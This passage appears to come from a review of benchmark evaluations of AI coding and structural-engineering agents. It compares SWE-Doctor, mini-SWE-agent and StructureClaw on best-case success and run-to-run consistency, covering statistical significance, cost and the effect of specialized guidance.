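| SWE-Doctor | 54.0% | 70% | 40% |

Compared with mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Doctor solved six more problems at least once and eight more every time, so best-case success and repeatability can rise together. The diagnosis may help with both. On hard problems, it gives the agent facts that it might never have found, and on easier problems, the agent no longer has to find those facts again in each run.

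The evidence for higher best-case success is weak, however. By an exact McNemar test, SWE-Doctor's six-problem lead over mini-SWE-agent on any-of-five success is significant only if SWE-Doctor solved, at least once, every problem that mini-SWE-agent did. The gain in all-of-five success is significant if there were at most two problems that mini-SWE-agent solved every time and SWE-Doctor did not. SWE-Doctor's four-problem lead over live-SWE-agent on any-of-five success could not be significant, however much the sets of problems they solved overlapped.

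Guo and colleagues also chose GPT-5.4-mini partly because SWE-Doctor's advantage with it was already clear. On the full set of 107 problems, SWE-Doctor led mini-SWE-agent by 10.2 points with GPT-5.4-mini but only 1.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Diagnosis also adds to the cost. Averaged over five models, an attempt cost $0.64 with SWE-Doctor and $0.52 with mini-SWE-agent, so five SWE-Doctor attempts cost about as much as six mini-SWE-agent attempts.

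Less complete guidance did not help in an earlier experiment. Mini-SWE-agent solved 74 of 100 problems when it wrote its own test for the bug, and between 71 and 73 when it used a test from one of three specialized generators. These differences are small enough to be noise, but one case shows how guidance can limit an agent. A bug made Chinese characters unreadable on two kinds of page, and the supplied test checked only one. The agent fixed only that kind and stopped once the test passed.

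*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain in both measures. Its agents turn a description of a beam or building frame into a computer model, analyze it and report the results. In the automatic mode, the agent can use guidance specific to each type of structure, while in the generic mode it has only general guidance and the requested analysis. The agent chooses its own steps in both modes. Nine language models each attempted 50 standard tasks three times in each mode.

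| Outcome of three runs | Generic guidance | Specialized guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 14.0% | 67.3% |
| One or two succeed | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| None succeed | 70.7% | 5.8% |

Qin and colleagues chose not to report pass@3 because they did not want to reward retries, but it can be calculated from the last row. At least one run succeeded in 29.3% of cases with generic guidance and 94.2% with specialized guidance. Specialized guidance also produced more mixed results, because agents sometimes solved many tasks that they had always failed with generic guidance. A metric based only on agreement between runs would have counted this improvement as a loss of consistency.

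The two modes differ in their guidance, their checks and how the agent selects a method, so the experiment does not show which of these differences affected the results. The mode that performed better had more information about the task, as in SWE-Doctor but not in the COBOL experiment.

Qin and colleagues also replaced their specialized agent loop with a general one, OpenClaw, while keeping the same engineering tools and the model GLM-5.2. On 50 tasks with missing or conflicting information, the specialized loop succeeded all three times on 41 tasks, compared with 39 for the general loop. The general loop succeeded at least once on 49 tasks, compared with 48 for the specialized loop. The ranking therefore depends on the metric, but the differences are only two tasks and one task.
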